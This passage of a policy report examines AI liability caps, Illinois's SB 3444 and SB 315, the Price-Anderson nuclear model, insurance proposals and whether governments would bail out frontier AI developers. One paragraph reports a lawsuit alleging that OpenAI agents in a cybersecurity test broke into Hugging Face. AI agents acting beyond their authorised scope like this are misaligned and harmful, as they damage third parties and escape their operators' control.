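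That explanation fits the wording of OpenAI's April statements, which did not mention liability. It fits the bill itself less well, because the safety documents are only conditions for immunity. Without the immunity, SB 3444 would require almost nothing of developers. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". Still, the reversal led OpenAI to join Anthropic in endorsing a stricter bill, SB 315.

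The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the official history of the bill, shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline several times. On 22 May, the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, where bills start out, without voting on it. That was still the last recorded action in mid-June. If the Senate does not revive the bill, it will expire when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

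### The law Illinois passed instead

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require yearly independent audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, they must publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor to check that they do. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

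The act defines catastrophic risk much as SB 3444 does, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. But the harm must arise from a single incident, and the threshold determines which risks developers must manage, not which victims can sue. The act states that it does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

SB 315 therefore does not cap liability, but it adds little. The largest penalties, which only the attorney general can seek, are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's emergency management agency can also charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement of its ownership and contact details or to correct a false one. Those sums would hardly influence a company deciding whether to spend $120 million a year on a precaution. The audits may matter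 more, because a victim could use an auditor's finding that a developer broke its own safety rules as evidence of negligence.

### The Price-Anderson Act, a cap with money behind it

The US law on nuclear accidents sets a true cap on liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because electric utilities and reactor suppliers were unwilling to risk unlimited liability. *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, explains how the law works.

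Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of ordinary liability insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors split the excess equally, whichever reactor caused it, up to about $158 million per reactor. This second layer comes to $15.0 billion. A 5% surcharge can bring the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that.

Trout and colleagues count the government as a third layer. But the act does not set aside money for damage above the cap or specify where it would come from. Congress would have to decide what to do after the accident, so victims would then depend on something close to an implicit guarantee.

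In return for the cap, reactor owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. They must also show every year that they could pay their share of the second layer, for example with a letter of credit or a cash flow statement. If an owner fails to pay after an accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can pay instead. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, the NRC then gets a claim on all the owner's assets and can suspend the owner's licence.

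The first layer is cheap, with an average premium of about $1.5 million per site for 2025, or 0.3% of the amount insured, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The second costs the owners nothing unless there is an accident, and no accident has yet required it. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 produced the most claims, and insurers paid about $71 million, half of the $140 million of private cover then available.

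A much worse accident would strain the system. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit would be $47.8 billion for an accident like Fukushima's, which involved three reactors at one site. TEPCO's expected bill for compensation and decontamination is more than twice that. Victims might also wait a long time. Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full second layer would take over six years.

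The act is better at compensating victims than at making careless owners pay. If a company's only reactor caused $16 billion of damage, the company would pay about $166 million itself, and the owners of the other 94 reactors would pay most of the rest. The company would also lose its reactor. The prospect of that loss is a substantial deterrent, but it would exist without any liability law.

### Why estimates of the nuclear subsidy differ so much

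Critics of Price-Anderson regard its liability cap as a subsidy, because nuclear companies do not have to insure against the worst accidents. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated its value at about $22 million per reactor per year. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) reworked their calculation and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000.

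The main difficulty is that nobody has enough experience of severe accidents to know how likely they are. Suppose the worst accident would cause $100 billion of damage, leaving $83.7 billion above the cap. The value of the subsidy then depends directly on the estimated chance of that accident:

| Yearly chance per reactor | Expected damage above the cap, per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.4m |
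| 1 in 100,000 | $837,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $84,000 |

The answer also depends on what would happen without the act. If the reactor's owner had $20 billion and no insurance, victims of a $100 billion accident could collect $20 billion without the act and $16.3 billion with it, so the cap would cost them $3.7 billion. At an annual risk of 1 in 100,000, that is worth $37,000 a year instead of $837,000. The other $80 billion of damage would go unpaid even without the cap, because the owner would be insolvent. If the owner had only $10 billion, victims would receive $6.3 billion more with the act than without it.

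Trout and colleagues point out that the government has made a modest profit from Price-Anderson, because it collected fees and has had little to pay. There could still have been a subsidy, since an insurer that charged too little to cover a very rare disaster would also make a profit in every year without a disaster.

### Trout's proposal for AI developers

A cap can increase what victims receive if it is higher than the company's assets and insurance covers the difference. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, bases a proposal for AI on this idea. Developers of frontier models would be liable for catastrophes even if they had taken reasonable care. They alone would be liable, so victims would not have to sue everyone who had used or adapted the model. Their liability would be capped well above what they could pay themselves, and the law would require them to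 insure it.

For example, if an uninsured developer with $50 billion of assets causes $150 billion of harm under unlimited liability, victims get $50 billion. They would get $100 billion if liability were capped at that amount and fully insured. The insured developer may also have more reason to be careful. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 0.1%, a precaution that halves it saves the uninsured developer an expected $25 million a year. An insurer that could observe the precaution would save an expected $50 million a year, and could pass that on through a lower premium.

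Trout also expects compulsory insurance to correct for overconfidence. The developers that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the risk, and insurance would make them pay a premium each year based on someone else's estimate of it. Trout thinks insurers covering AI disasters would have to pool their funds, which would give them a shared reason to inspect developers and pay for safety research.

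The nuclear industry offers some support for this. Its insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and one insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the companies check one another's safety. The institute once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by telling the company's board and the NRC about warnings that managers had ignored.

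The argument depends on where lawmakers set the cap. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to do less without making them more careful. But Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $900 billion. A court could never collect that much, because the shares would collapse after a disaster, but the shareholders could lose it. For a company that valuable, a $200 billion cap might protect shareholders, which Trout wants to avoid. The cap would also be too low to make the hypothetical developer at the start of this report buy its precaution.

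Trout later estimated that the largest available insurance policy would cover about $20 billion, a tenth of the suggested cap. Developers would have to insure one another, or the government would have to take on the rest.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a government programme for losses that private insurers cannot cover. The government could not credibly refuse to help after a catastrophe, so it might as well charge beforehand. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, based on the computing power used and on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Respondents would earn more when their answer turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, which rewards honesty if most others are honest too. Developers would want to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a company's own answers when setting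 its fee.

Trout criticises the fees nuclear operators paid for government protection because the fees depended only on a plant's maximum power, so running the plant more safely did not reduce them. The AI programme would repeat this mistake if the survey produced a single price for each amount of computing power, because a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. Fees would have to reflect each company's safeguards, which outsiders find hard to judge.

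There are also broader doubts about copying the nuclear model. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI but concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an AI incident, and SB 3444's definition of critical harm illustrates this problem. Weil argued that experts broadly know which rules prevent nuclear accidents but do not yet know this for AI, so government cover without comparable regulation would mean giving up on reducing the risk. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, preferred to start by requiring insurance, because insurers would then have to estimate the risks.

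### Comparing a written limit with an implicit guarantee

SB 3444 and Price-Anderson both limit liability in writing. Price-Anderson takes away part of victims' claims and guarantees the rest, while SB 3444 would take away all of them, so victims would have to turn to the state. A developer that owed no damages would be less likely to need a rescue, but the public could still pay for the disaster.

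A written limit would also protect a developer that no government would rescue, whereas an implicit guarantee favours firms whose collapse would hurt others. A government that rescues a firm can take it from its owners, as the FDIC did with most of Continental Illinois, but under SB 3444 shareholders would keep the firm because it would owe nothing.

One clear advantage of a written limit is that people can read it and object before it takes effect. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which campaigned for SB 315, said that 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. A campaign group's poll is not neutral evidence, but OpenAI did drop its support for the immunity about a month after the controversy began. By contrast, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac received billions of dollars a year from their implicit guarantee without Congress ever voting on the subsidy.

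| | SB 3444 (not enacted) | Price-Anderson Act | Implicit guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Known in advance, except that a court must decide whether the developer was reckless | High up to the cap; above it, Congress decides | Unknown until a crisis |
| Who is protected | Shareholders and lenders, but not victims | Reactor owners and their lenders, and victims up to about $16.3bn | Usually lenders, sometimes shareholders or victims |
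| Price charged | None | Insurance premiums, and a share of the cost of other owners' accidents | None in advance |
| Conditions | No intent or recklessness, and published safety documents or an accepted substitute | A licence, insurance, proof of ability to pay and few legal defences | None in advance, though a government can impose some during a rescue |
| Do shareholders keep the firm? | Yes | Yes, if it survives the loss of its plant | Often not, though TEPCO's kept a stake |
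| Visibility to voters | High, because legislators debate the text | High, because Congress must renew the act | Low until a rescue happens |

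## OpenAI and the US government: is a rescue expected?

Unlike a bill such as SB 3444, which voters can read before it takes effect, an implicit guarantee is usually hidden until a government acts on it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a partial exception. In late 2025 two of its executives spoke publicly about the government backing AI companies, and in 2026 it reportedly offered the government some of its shares.

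In the argument that followed, people used "bailout" and "backstop" for three kinds of help:

| | Support for data centres | Rescue after commercial failure | Rescue after a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has gone wrong? | Nothing yet | The firm earns too little to pay its bills | The firm's model has caused more harm than it can pay for |
| When does the government commit itself? | Before construction | During a financial crisis | After the disaster |
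| Who gains most directly? | Lenders and builders | Lenders and suppliers, perhaps shareholders | Victims, perhaps lenders and shareholders |

Only a rescue after a catastrophe works like a liability cap, but the three overlap. If the government guaranteed a developer's data-centre loans, it would normally have to repay the lenders after any default, including one caused by a disaster. A guarantee meant to speed up construction could therefore weaken safety incentives as much as the certainty that lenders would be rescued. That certainty was enough to stop the hypothetical developer at the start of this report from buying its precaution.

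### Altman on the "insurer of last resort"

On 17 October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in front of a conference audience. The transcript is in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Cowen said that the federal government insures nuclear plants because people worry about them even if they are safe, and asked whether the same would happen to AI companies. (Private insurers actually write the first layer of nuclear cover, and the operators share the second.)

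Altman answered that once something gets "sufficiently huge", the federal government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", whether or not anyone has written that down. He gave financial crises and badly run insurance companies as examples. Because AI's economic impact would be so large, he expected the government to end up in that role for AI too, but "in a different way" from what Cowen meant, and without writing insurance policies as it might for nuclear power.

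Cowen thought a government insurer of last resort was inevitable and worried about an insurer of first resort, one that pays before private insurers do. "I don't want that either," Altman said. Cowen pointed out that the government was already buying shares in companies such as Intel. Altman could imagine the government getting more involved with AI companies if the social contract had to change. But he said OpenAI was trying to work with capitalism as it exists and did not want the government writing its insurance policies.

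Altman answered a question about accidents with examples from finance, so listeners could reasonably think he meant either. Three weeks later he said the exchange was about something going catastrophically wrong, such as criminals using AI to attack critical infrastructure, and not about bailing out a company.

On either reading, Altman was predicting what the government would do, not asking it to do anything. But moral hazard depends on what managers predict. Altman evidently believed that the government would bear the largest losses from AI. The incentive to take care depends mostly on whether he expected the government to protect OpenAI's investors as well as the victims, which is less clear.

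### The "backstop" remark and the denials

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance the chips in data centres. Chips lose value quickly, so lenders charge higher interest on loans secured by them. If a federal guarantee cut the rate on $100 billion of loans by two percentage points, the borrowers would save $2 billion a year.

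Friar soon withdrew the remark, saying she had worded it badly. The next day Altman wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions or lose in the market, and that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

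David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also ruled out a bailout that day. His reason was that the country had at least five major frontier model companies, and "if one fails, others will take its place" (Albergotti 2025, *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*). On 7 November, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans for a financial backstop (Bloomberg 2025, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*).

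These denials do not rule out every kind of rescue. Altman rejected guarantees for data centres and rescues of companies that lose in the market. Sacks's reason applies if one company fails while its rivals stay healthy. Nobody promised to withhold help after a catastrophe, and Altman had just predicted that some kind of help would come. The denials also do not bind future governments, and lenders ignored similar denials about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

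They may still have had an effect. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* argues that OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than it would from an actual bailout, which might not restore investors' trust. The impression makes politicians reluctant to end policies that favour AI, and it reassures companies and foreign governments considering investing in OpenAI's projects. It is most effective when nobody mentions it openly. Friar's remark alerted critics and led the White House to rule out a bailout.

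After the rescue of Continental Illinois, the New York Fed's president wanted officials to stay ambiguous so that no bank could count on protection. According to Leicht, ambiguity helped OpenAI because officials, by saying nothing, had not ruled anything out. Both can be true, because ambiguity makes a rescue seem less likely to lenders who were sure of one, as they nearly were with the largest banks, and more likely to lenders who would otherwise have expected none.

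### What OpenAI had asked for

OpenAI had asked for some public support before Friar spoke. *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, describes two letters from OpenAI to the White House's science and technology office. In March 2025 OpenAI recommended tax credits, loans and other help for companies building AI infrastructure. In October it asked the office and Congress to extend a chip-making tax credit to more of the AI supply chain.

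These requests are consistent with Altman's denial, but they show how much it left out. A tax credit lowers a project's cost but doesn't cover its losses, so it creates little moral hazard. If a borrower fails, the public loses money on either a government loan or a loan guarantee, though a guarantee requires no government money upfront.

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Altman on 29 January 2026. She accused OpenAI of laying the groundwork for government guarantees, and asked how it would meet its spending commitments and when it would seek a bailout. OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 and an estimated $11.5 billion in the third quarter, and had committed to spending nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years. Warren accepted that tax credits and loan guarantees can be useful, but objected to taxpayers carrying the risk while executives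 and investors took the profits.

The White House had not answered a similar letter that Warren sent in November 2025. Its silence is only weak evidence, since administrations often ignore letters from the other party.

### Offers of a government stake

In June 2026, President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would make the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further.

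On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, valued the stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. The talks were at an early stage, and the proposal might extend to 5% stakes in other developers and might need an act of Congress. OpenAI reportedly first raised the idea with the White House more than a year earlier, which would be several months before Friar's remark.

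Anthropic, by contrast, had not discussed a government stake with the White House, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). In October, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a public-benefit fund, and possibly more if it met certain revenue targets (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk urged the company to give the shares to the public and pledged SpaceX stock to every American child, and that Anthropic would not say whether Americans would receive its shares directly.

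In an interview published on 1 October, Trump still left open a government stake in the AI companies. He ruled out nationalising them but said of taking shares, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump cited the government's 10% holding in Intel as a success.

A stake in an AI firm would give the government little financial reason to rescue it. If the hypothetical developer had given the government 5% of its $200 billion of equity, the government would lose $10 billion by letting the firm fail, while rescuing the lenders would cost up to $100 billion. The stake would also do little to discourage regulation. A safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the government about $4.3 billion on its shares, which is small compared with the harm such a rule might prevent.

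The political effect could be larger. A president who had called the company a partner would find its bankruptcy more embarrassing. If millions of families owned shares, directly or through a fund, wiping out shareholders would also be harder than it was at Continental Illinois. That last point is speculation, but it matters because shareholder losses were the main discipline left in most of the bank rescues.

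A donated stake could also look like payment for a guarantee, but it would be a poor form of payment because OpenAI would give up the same 5% however careful it was. Nuclear operators likewise paid the same fee however safely they ran their plants. The FDIC, by contrast, took 80% of Continental after the bank had failed, at the owners' expense.

### What a catastrophe would require of the government

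Trout asks whether the frontier AI industry is too big to fail, and sets out two conditions for charity hazard. An AI catastrophe must be big enough to force an emergency response, and the government must see the industry as critical enough to the economy or national security to prop up afterwards.

Trout considers the first condition met until researchers can rule out more of the dangers, such as AI-assisted biological weapons and agents that disable critical infrastructure. The second condition looks increasingly likely to be met, because administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as vital.

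Both conditions concern the industry as a whole. They are enough to make some public help likely, but that help limits a particular firm's losses only if it reaches the firm or its investors. A government could contain the damage, compensate the victims and subsidise the surviving developers while the firm responsible went bankrupt.

The less obvious kinds of help that Trout lists can benefit a firm that is nowhere near bankruptcy. Suppose a developer's model helps criminals shut down a power grid, causing $30 billion of losses for which the developer is liable. The government spends $4 billion of that on emergency work and never bills the developer. It later gives the developer a contract that earns $1 billion of extra profit. The developer loses $25 billion instead of $30 billion, though few people would call this a bailout. If the yearly chance of the accident was 0.1%, a precaution that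 halved it would save the firm an average of $12.5 million a year instead of $15 million.

That is a modest loss of incentive, and the government could avoid most of it by billing the firm for the emergency work. It could also leave some of that work to the private sector. Trout notes that under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear insurers are part of the official emergency plan and keep staff ready to pay immediate relief and handle claims.

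Trout also points out that a disaster might provoke harsh regulation instead of a bailout, and that the more likely such regulation seems, the less one should expect a bailout. An angry public would want to punish the industry, and a firm that expects punishment has a reason to be careful.

But as Trout says, a backlash and a bailout are only partly incompatible. Japan's government held TEPCO liable without limit and tightened nuclear regulation, and the company's leaders were replaced, yet the government still kept TEPCO in business. A backlash could even make a bailout more likely if it put several developers in financial trouble at once.

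### The case for a rescue after commercial failure

Leicht identifies three reasons why people might expect the government to save OpenAI if it ran out of money.

The stock market is one reason the government might rescue OpenAI. Investors' hopes for AI have driven much of the market's rise, and a president who takes pride in share prices would not want OpenAI's collapse to end it. Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump intervened to restore Jensen Huang as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the company's shares soared, and that critics saw this as the first government bailout of the AI industry. "Bailout" is too strong a word, because the state took on none of Nvidia's losses, but the episode suggests that the president is willing to intervene personally in a company on which the market depends.

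OpenAI has also tied its fortunes to those of many other organisations. It has financing and supply deals with Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and the data-centre company CoreWeave, among others, and infrastructure projects with foreign governments. Some of the deals are circular, in that a supplier invests in OpenAI, which then buys that supplier's products. If OpenAI failed, its partners would lose both a customer and an investment, so they would have good reason to lobby for a rescue. The regulators who saved Continental Illinois were similarly worried about the banks that had lent to it.

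National security is the remaining reason. Albergotti cites the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who argued that a government backstop "is not as insane as it sounds", because people who say the United States must beat China in AI at all costs will struggle to object when that requires public money. Leicht agrees that keeping American firms at the frontier is in the public interest, and thinks some financial support for the industry is justified.

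### The case against

Leicht nevertheless doubts that a bailout was ever likely. Governments rescue companies for their jobs or their strategic value. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, which does not decide presidential elections. The carmakers the government saved in 2008 and 2009 employed many workers in Michigan, which both parties compete for.

The government rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 for its military value, and OpenAI could make a similar argument. But the argument would be weakest if OpenAI needed rescuing because it could not earn enough to pay its bills, since people would then question whether AI was as valuable as its supporters had promised. There would be less room for that doubt after a catastrophe, because a model that had caused enormous damage would obviously be powerful, and a government might be even less willing to let a rival country take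 the lead.

Much of OpenAI's promised spending is also for data centres not yet built and chips not yet delivered. If OpenAI failed, those plans would shrink or pass to other companies, which could also use the existing data centres and hire the staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all the employees said they would move to Microsoft. Albergotti thinks that the failure of a technology company usefully spreads its talent to other companies.

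If OpenAI failed, other firms could hire its staff and use the data centres, which would limit the damage to the economy but would not protect lenders. Staff who leave take much of the company's value with them, and creditors cannot seize it. Data centres could keep running for other customers and still sell for much less than the loans that paid for them. The government therefore has a reason not to intervene, even though these losses would make lenders want it to.

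AI is also unpopular. Warren's letter cites average stock awards of $1.5 million per OpenAI employee, which would be hard to defend if taxpayers bailed the company out. Trump's supporters have grown uneasy about AI, according to Lichtenberg. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asked Democrats to reject a bailout in advance.

The biggest difference from a bank may be that ChatGPT's users have no deposits to withdraw. Officials had one weekend to deal with the run on Silicon Valley Bank. An AI company that loses money can still face a kind of run if investors refuse to provide more funding, but it would normally have months to cut spending, sell assets or find a buyer. A bankruptcy court could then handle much of the restructuring, as one did for United Airlines. A company with heavy short-term debt would have less time.

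### Would saving the industry mean saving each firm?

Sacks argued that the country needs AI companies but not any particular one. Leicht accepts this in principle but doubts that it would work in practice. OpenAI has become almost synonymous with AI, and its failure could frighten investors away from its rivals and break the chain of deals that those rivals also depend on.

The answer depends on what else fails, and a government would have other ways to limit the damage:

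| Situation | What would the public need? | Cheaper alternative to rescuing the developer |
|---|---|---|
| One developer fails, and its rivals are healthy | Continued service for its customers | Let rivals take over the customers or buy the company |
| One developer fails, and its suppliers cannot repay their loans | Working data centres and a stable credit market | Lend to solvent suppliers, and let the developer go bankrupt |
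| Several developers fail together | At least one working provider | Finance a new owner for the best assets, and wipe out the old shareholders |
| A developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for | Help for victims, and perhaps continued service | Pay victims directly, and run the service under court protection |

Each of these alternatives has a drawback. A sale to a rival would leave fewer companies and make the next failure harder to handle, a problem Switzerland has faced since UBS bought Credit Suisse. Saving the suppliers' lenders would still encourage them to finance risky projects. A service that had just caused a catastrophe might be unsafe to run at all.

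The table also shows why an expected rescue of the industry may not protect the people who make safety decisions. If OpenAI's managers expected the government to keep the data centres running but replace management and wipe out the shareholders, they would have almost as much to lose as without a rescue. If the government treated owners and lenders as it did in most of the bank cases, the expected rescue would weaken the incentive for safety mainly through the price of debt.

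### Two governments in court with AI firms

Two recent disputes show that American governments are willing to act against frontier AI firms.

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The break-in was carried out by OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test, and California alleges that inadequate safeguards made it foreseeable. In October Trump had threatened to penalize companies whose agents breached government systems, but added that he did not have to destroy the industry.

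The suit makes it more likely that AI developers will have to pay for ordinary harm, but it is little evidence of whether the government would rescue one. Any damages would probably be small for a company valued at $852 billion, so nobody will have to decide whether to save it. California would not make that decision anyway, since only the federal government could easily afford a rescue.

The federal dispute with Anthropic is more relevant. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, writing "We don't need it" (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). Government lawyers called the company an "unacceptable risk to national security".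 A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, though a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other companies' models and said it would no longer depend on a single provider. This is the best practical evidence for Sacks's claim that one developer can replace another. The Pentagon made most of the switch in a few months, by choice and while its old supplier was still operating.

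It is weaker evidence that the government would let Anthropic fail. The company was thriving, so officials could punish it without endangering anyone else. The Pentagon could switch to other developers only because they had working models, which might not be true in a crisis that hit them all. Political relations also change quickly. Trump had dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, two days after the appeals court's ruling.

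The contrast with OpenAI raises a different problem, because lenders might come to think that the government would save a developer in which it held shares, but not one it had called a security risk. On Hakenes and Schnabel's account, the unprotected rival takes more risk in this situation.

### Why the way a firm raises money matters

An expected rescue affects AI firms differently depending on who has money to lose.

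Anthropic has relied mostly on shareholders for funding. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports that its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It recorded an accounting loss of about $80 billion because its rising share price made its notes more valuable, and Mowshowitz considers those notes effectively converted into shares already.

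A rescue that saved only lenders would mean little to a firm funded by shares. Suppose a developer has no debt, is worth the $965 billion that Deutscher's figures imply for Anthropic in July, and faces the same 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. It would buy the $120 million precaution unless it thought a rescue that spared its shareholders was more than 75% likely, and few people would be that confident. If the law capped its damages at $20 billion, however, liability would no longer give it enough reason to buy the precaution. A legal cap could therefore do far more harm than a vague hope of rescue when a company is rich and funded by shares.

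However, a catastrophe would also drive away customers. If shareholders expected to lose a quarter of the company's value that way, that alone would justify the precaution, with or without a cap.

Even Anthropic has debt-like obligations. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, six times its cash. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a blog post by the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors, describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Its lenders therefore rely mainly on Broadcom, and the interest they charge would show little about whether they expect the US government to rescue Anthropic.

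Some commitments are also easier to cancel than others. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power under an agreement that runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore leave after paying about $3.75 billion during the notice period, so SpaceX bears most of the risk of losing Anthropic as a customer.

OpenAI had larger losses and commitments in the figures Warren cites, and its partners have borrowed to build what it promised to use. A rescue of OpenAI would therefore help its partners' lenders as well as its own. The partners' lenders have the most reason to care about a federal backstop, even though they have never lent to OpenAI.

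Google and Meta are in a different position because they earn large profits from other businesses. They could pay for a very costly disaster themselves, as BP did, so they would need a rescue only after a much larger disaster. But a parent company can limit its liability by putting risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. The subsidiary would be judgment-proof, and victims could collect little unless a court also held the parent responsible.

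### What market prices can show

Economists have used decades of bond prices to estimate the funding advantage that large banks get from an expected rescue. Nobody appears to have isolated such an advantage for a frontier AI firm. Existing prices reflect too many other things, such as doubts about AI revenue and guarantees from partners.

Prospectuses offer little evidence about whether investors expect a rescue. Anthropic's warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and lists the Pentagon dispute as a risk, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies list such risks partly so that investors cannot later accuse them of hiding anything. The warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers took a catastrophe seriously enough to mention it, but it doesn't show who investors think would pay for one.

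A researcher could test for an expected rescue by comparing companies that have borrowed to build data centres for OpenAI with similar borrowers whose customers are not AI developers. The comparison could focus on the days around 5 to 7 November 2025, when Friar raised the prospect of a government guarantee and officials then denied it, and on 2 July 2026, when news of the 5% offer came out.

Suppose a data-centre company has a 4% yearly chance of insolvency, its lenders would lose half their money without a rescue, and they put the chance of a rescue at 20%. They would charge 160 basis points above the government's rate, by the formula used earlier for banks. If the denials convinced them that the chance of a rescue was only 5%, the spread would rise to 190 basis points.

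Friar's remark could have raised hopes of a rescue and also suggested that OpenAI was short of money, so a reaction to it would be harder to interpret. If lenders now thought that the data-centre company had a 5% chance of insolvency and a 36% chance of rescue, the spread would still be 160 basis points, and a researcher who looked only at bonds would conclude that nothing had changed. The researcher could separate the two effects by also looking at the company's share price, which should fall if the risk of insolvency rises but would not rise much if a rescue were expected to save only the lenders. The test would also need to allow for general AI news, which moved many of these prices at the same time.

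Even a good test would mostly measure whether lenders expect a rescue after commercial failure, when the rescue of interest is one after a catastrophe. Suppose lenders to a developer see a 4% yearly chance of commercial failure, in which they would lose half their money, and a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, in which they would lose everything. If they expected no rescue, they would charge a spread of 210 basis points, with 200 for the first risk and 10 for the second. If they became certain that the government would repay them after a catastrophe, the spread would fall to 200. It would fall by the same amount if they instead raised their estimate of the chance of a rescue after commercial failure by five percentage points.

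Bond prices could therefore show no sign that lenders expect a rescue after a catastrophe, even if all of them do. Researchers could learn more by asking lenders whether they consider catastrophic risk when they set their terms, and whether they would charge a careless developer more. If they wouldn't, lenders are already doing little to discourage carelessness, and expecting a rescue can't reduce that by much.

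## Bank reforms adapted to frontier AI firms

Governments may never be able to tell from bond prices whether lenders expect a rescue after an AI catastrophe, but they could act without knowing, as bank regulators did when they set capital surcharges. Most of the tools used to regulate banks have rough counterparts among proposals for AI, though some campaigners would rather forbid rescues altogether.

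### Charging rivals for one firm's disaster

US banks paid for the protection of Silicon Valley Bank's large depositors. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes something similar for AI. A developer that caused a catastrophe would pay what it could, and the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Friedman bases the proposal on the state guaranty funds through which American insurers cover the obligations of a failed insurer.

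The hypothetical developer at the start of this report could pay $300 billion of the $1 trillion of harm it caused. Suppose four rivals share the other $700 billion:

| | Share | Owes | Can pay | Pays | Has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | 40% | $280bn | $400bn | $280bn | $120bn |
| Rival B | 30% | $210bn | $250bn | $210bn | $40bn |
| Rival C | 20% | $140bn | $100bn | $100bn | $0 |
| Rival D | 10% | $70bn | $90bn | $70bn | $20bn |
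| Total | 100% | $700bn | $840bn | $660bn | $180bn |

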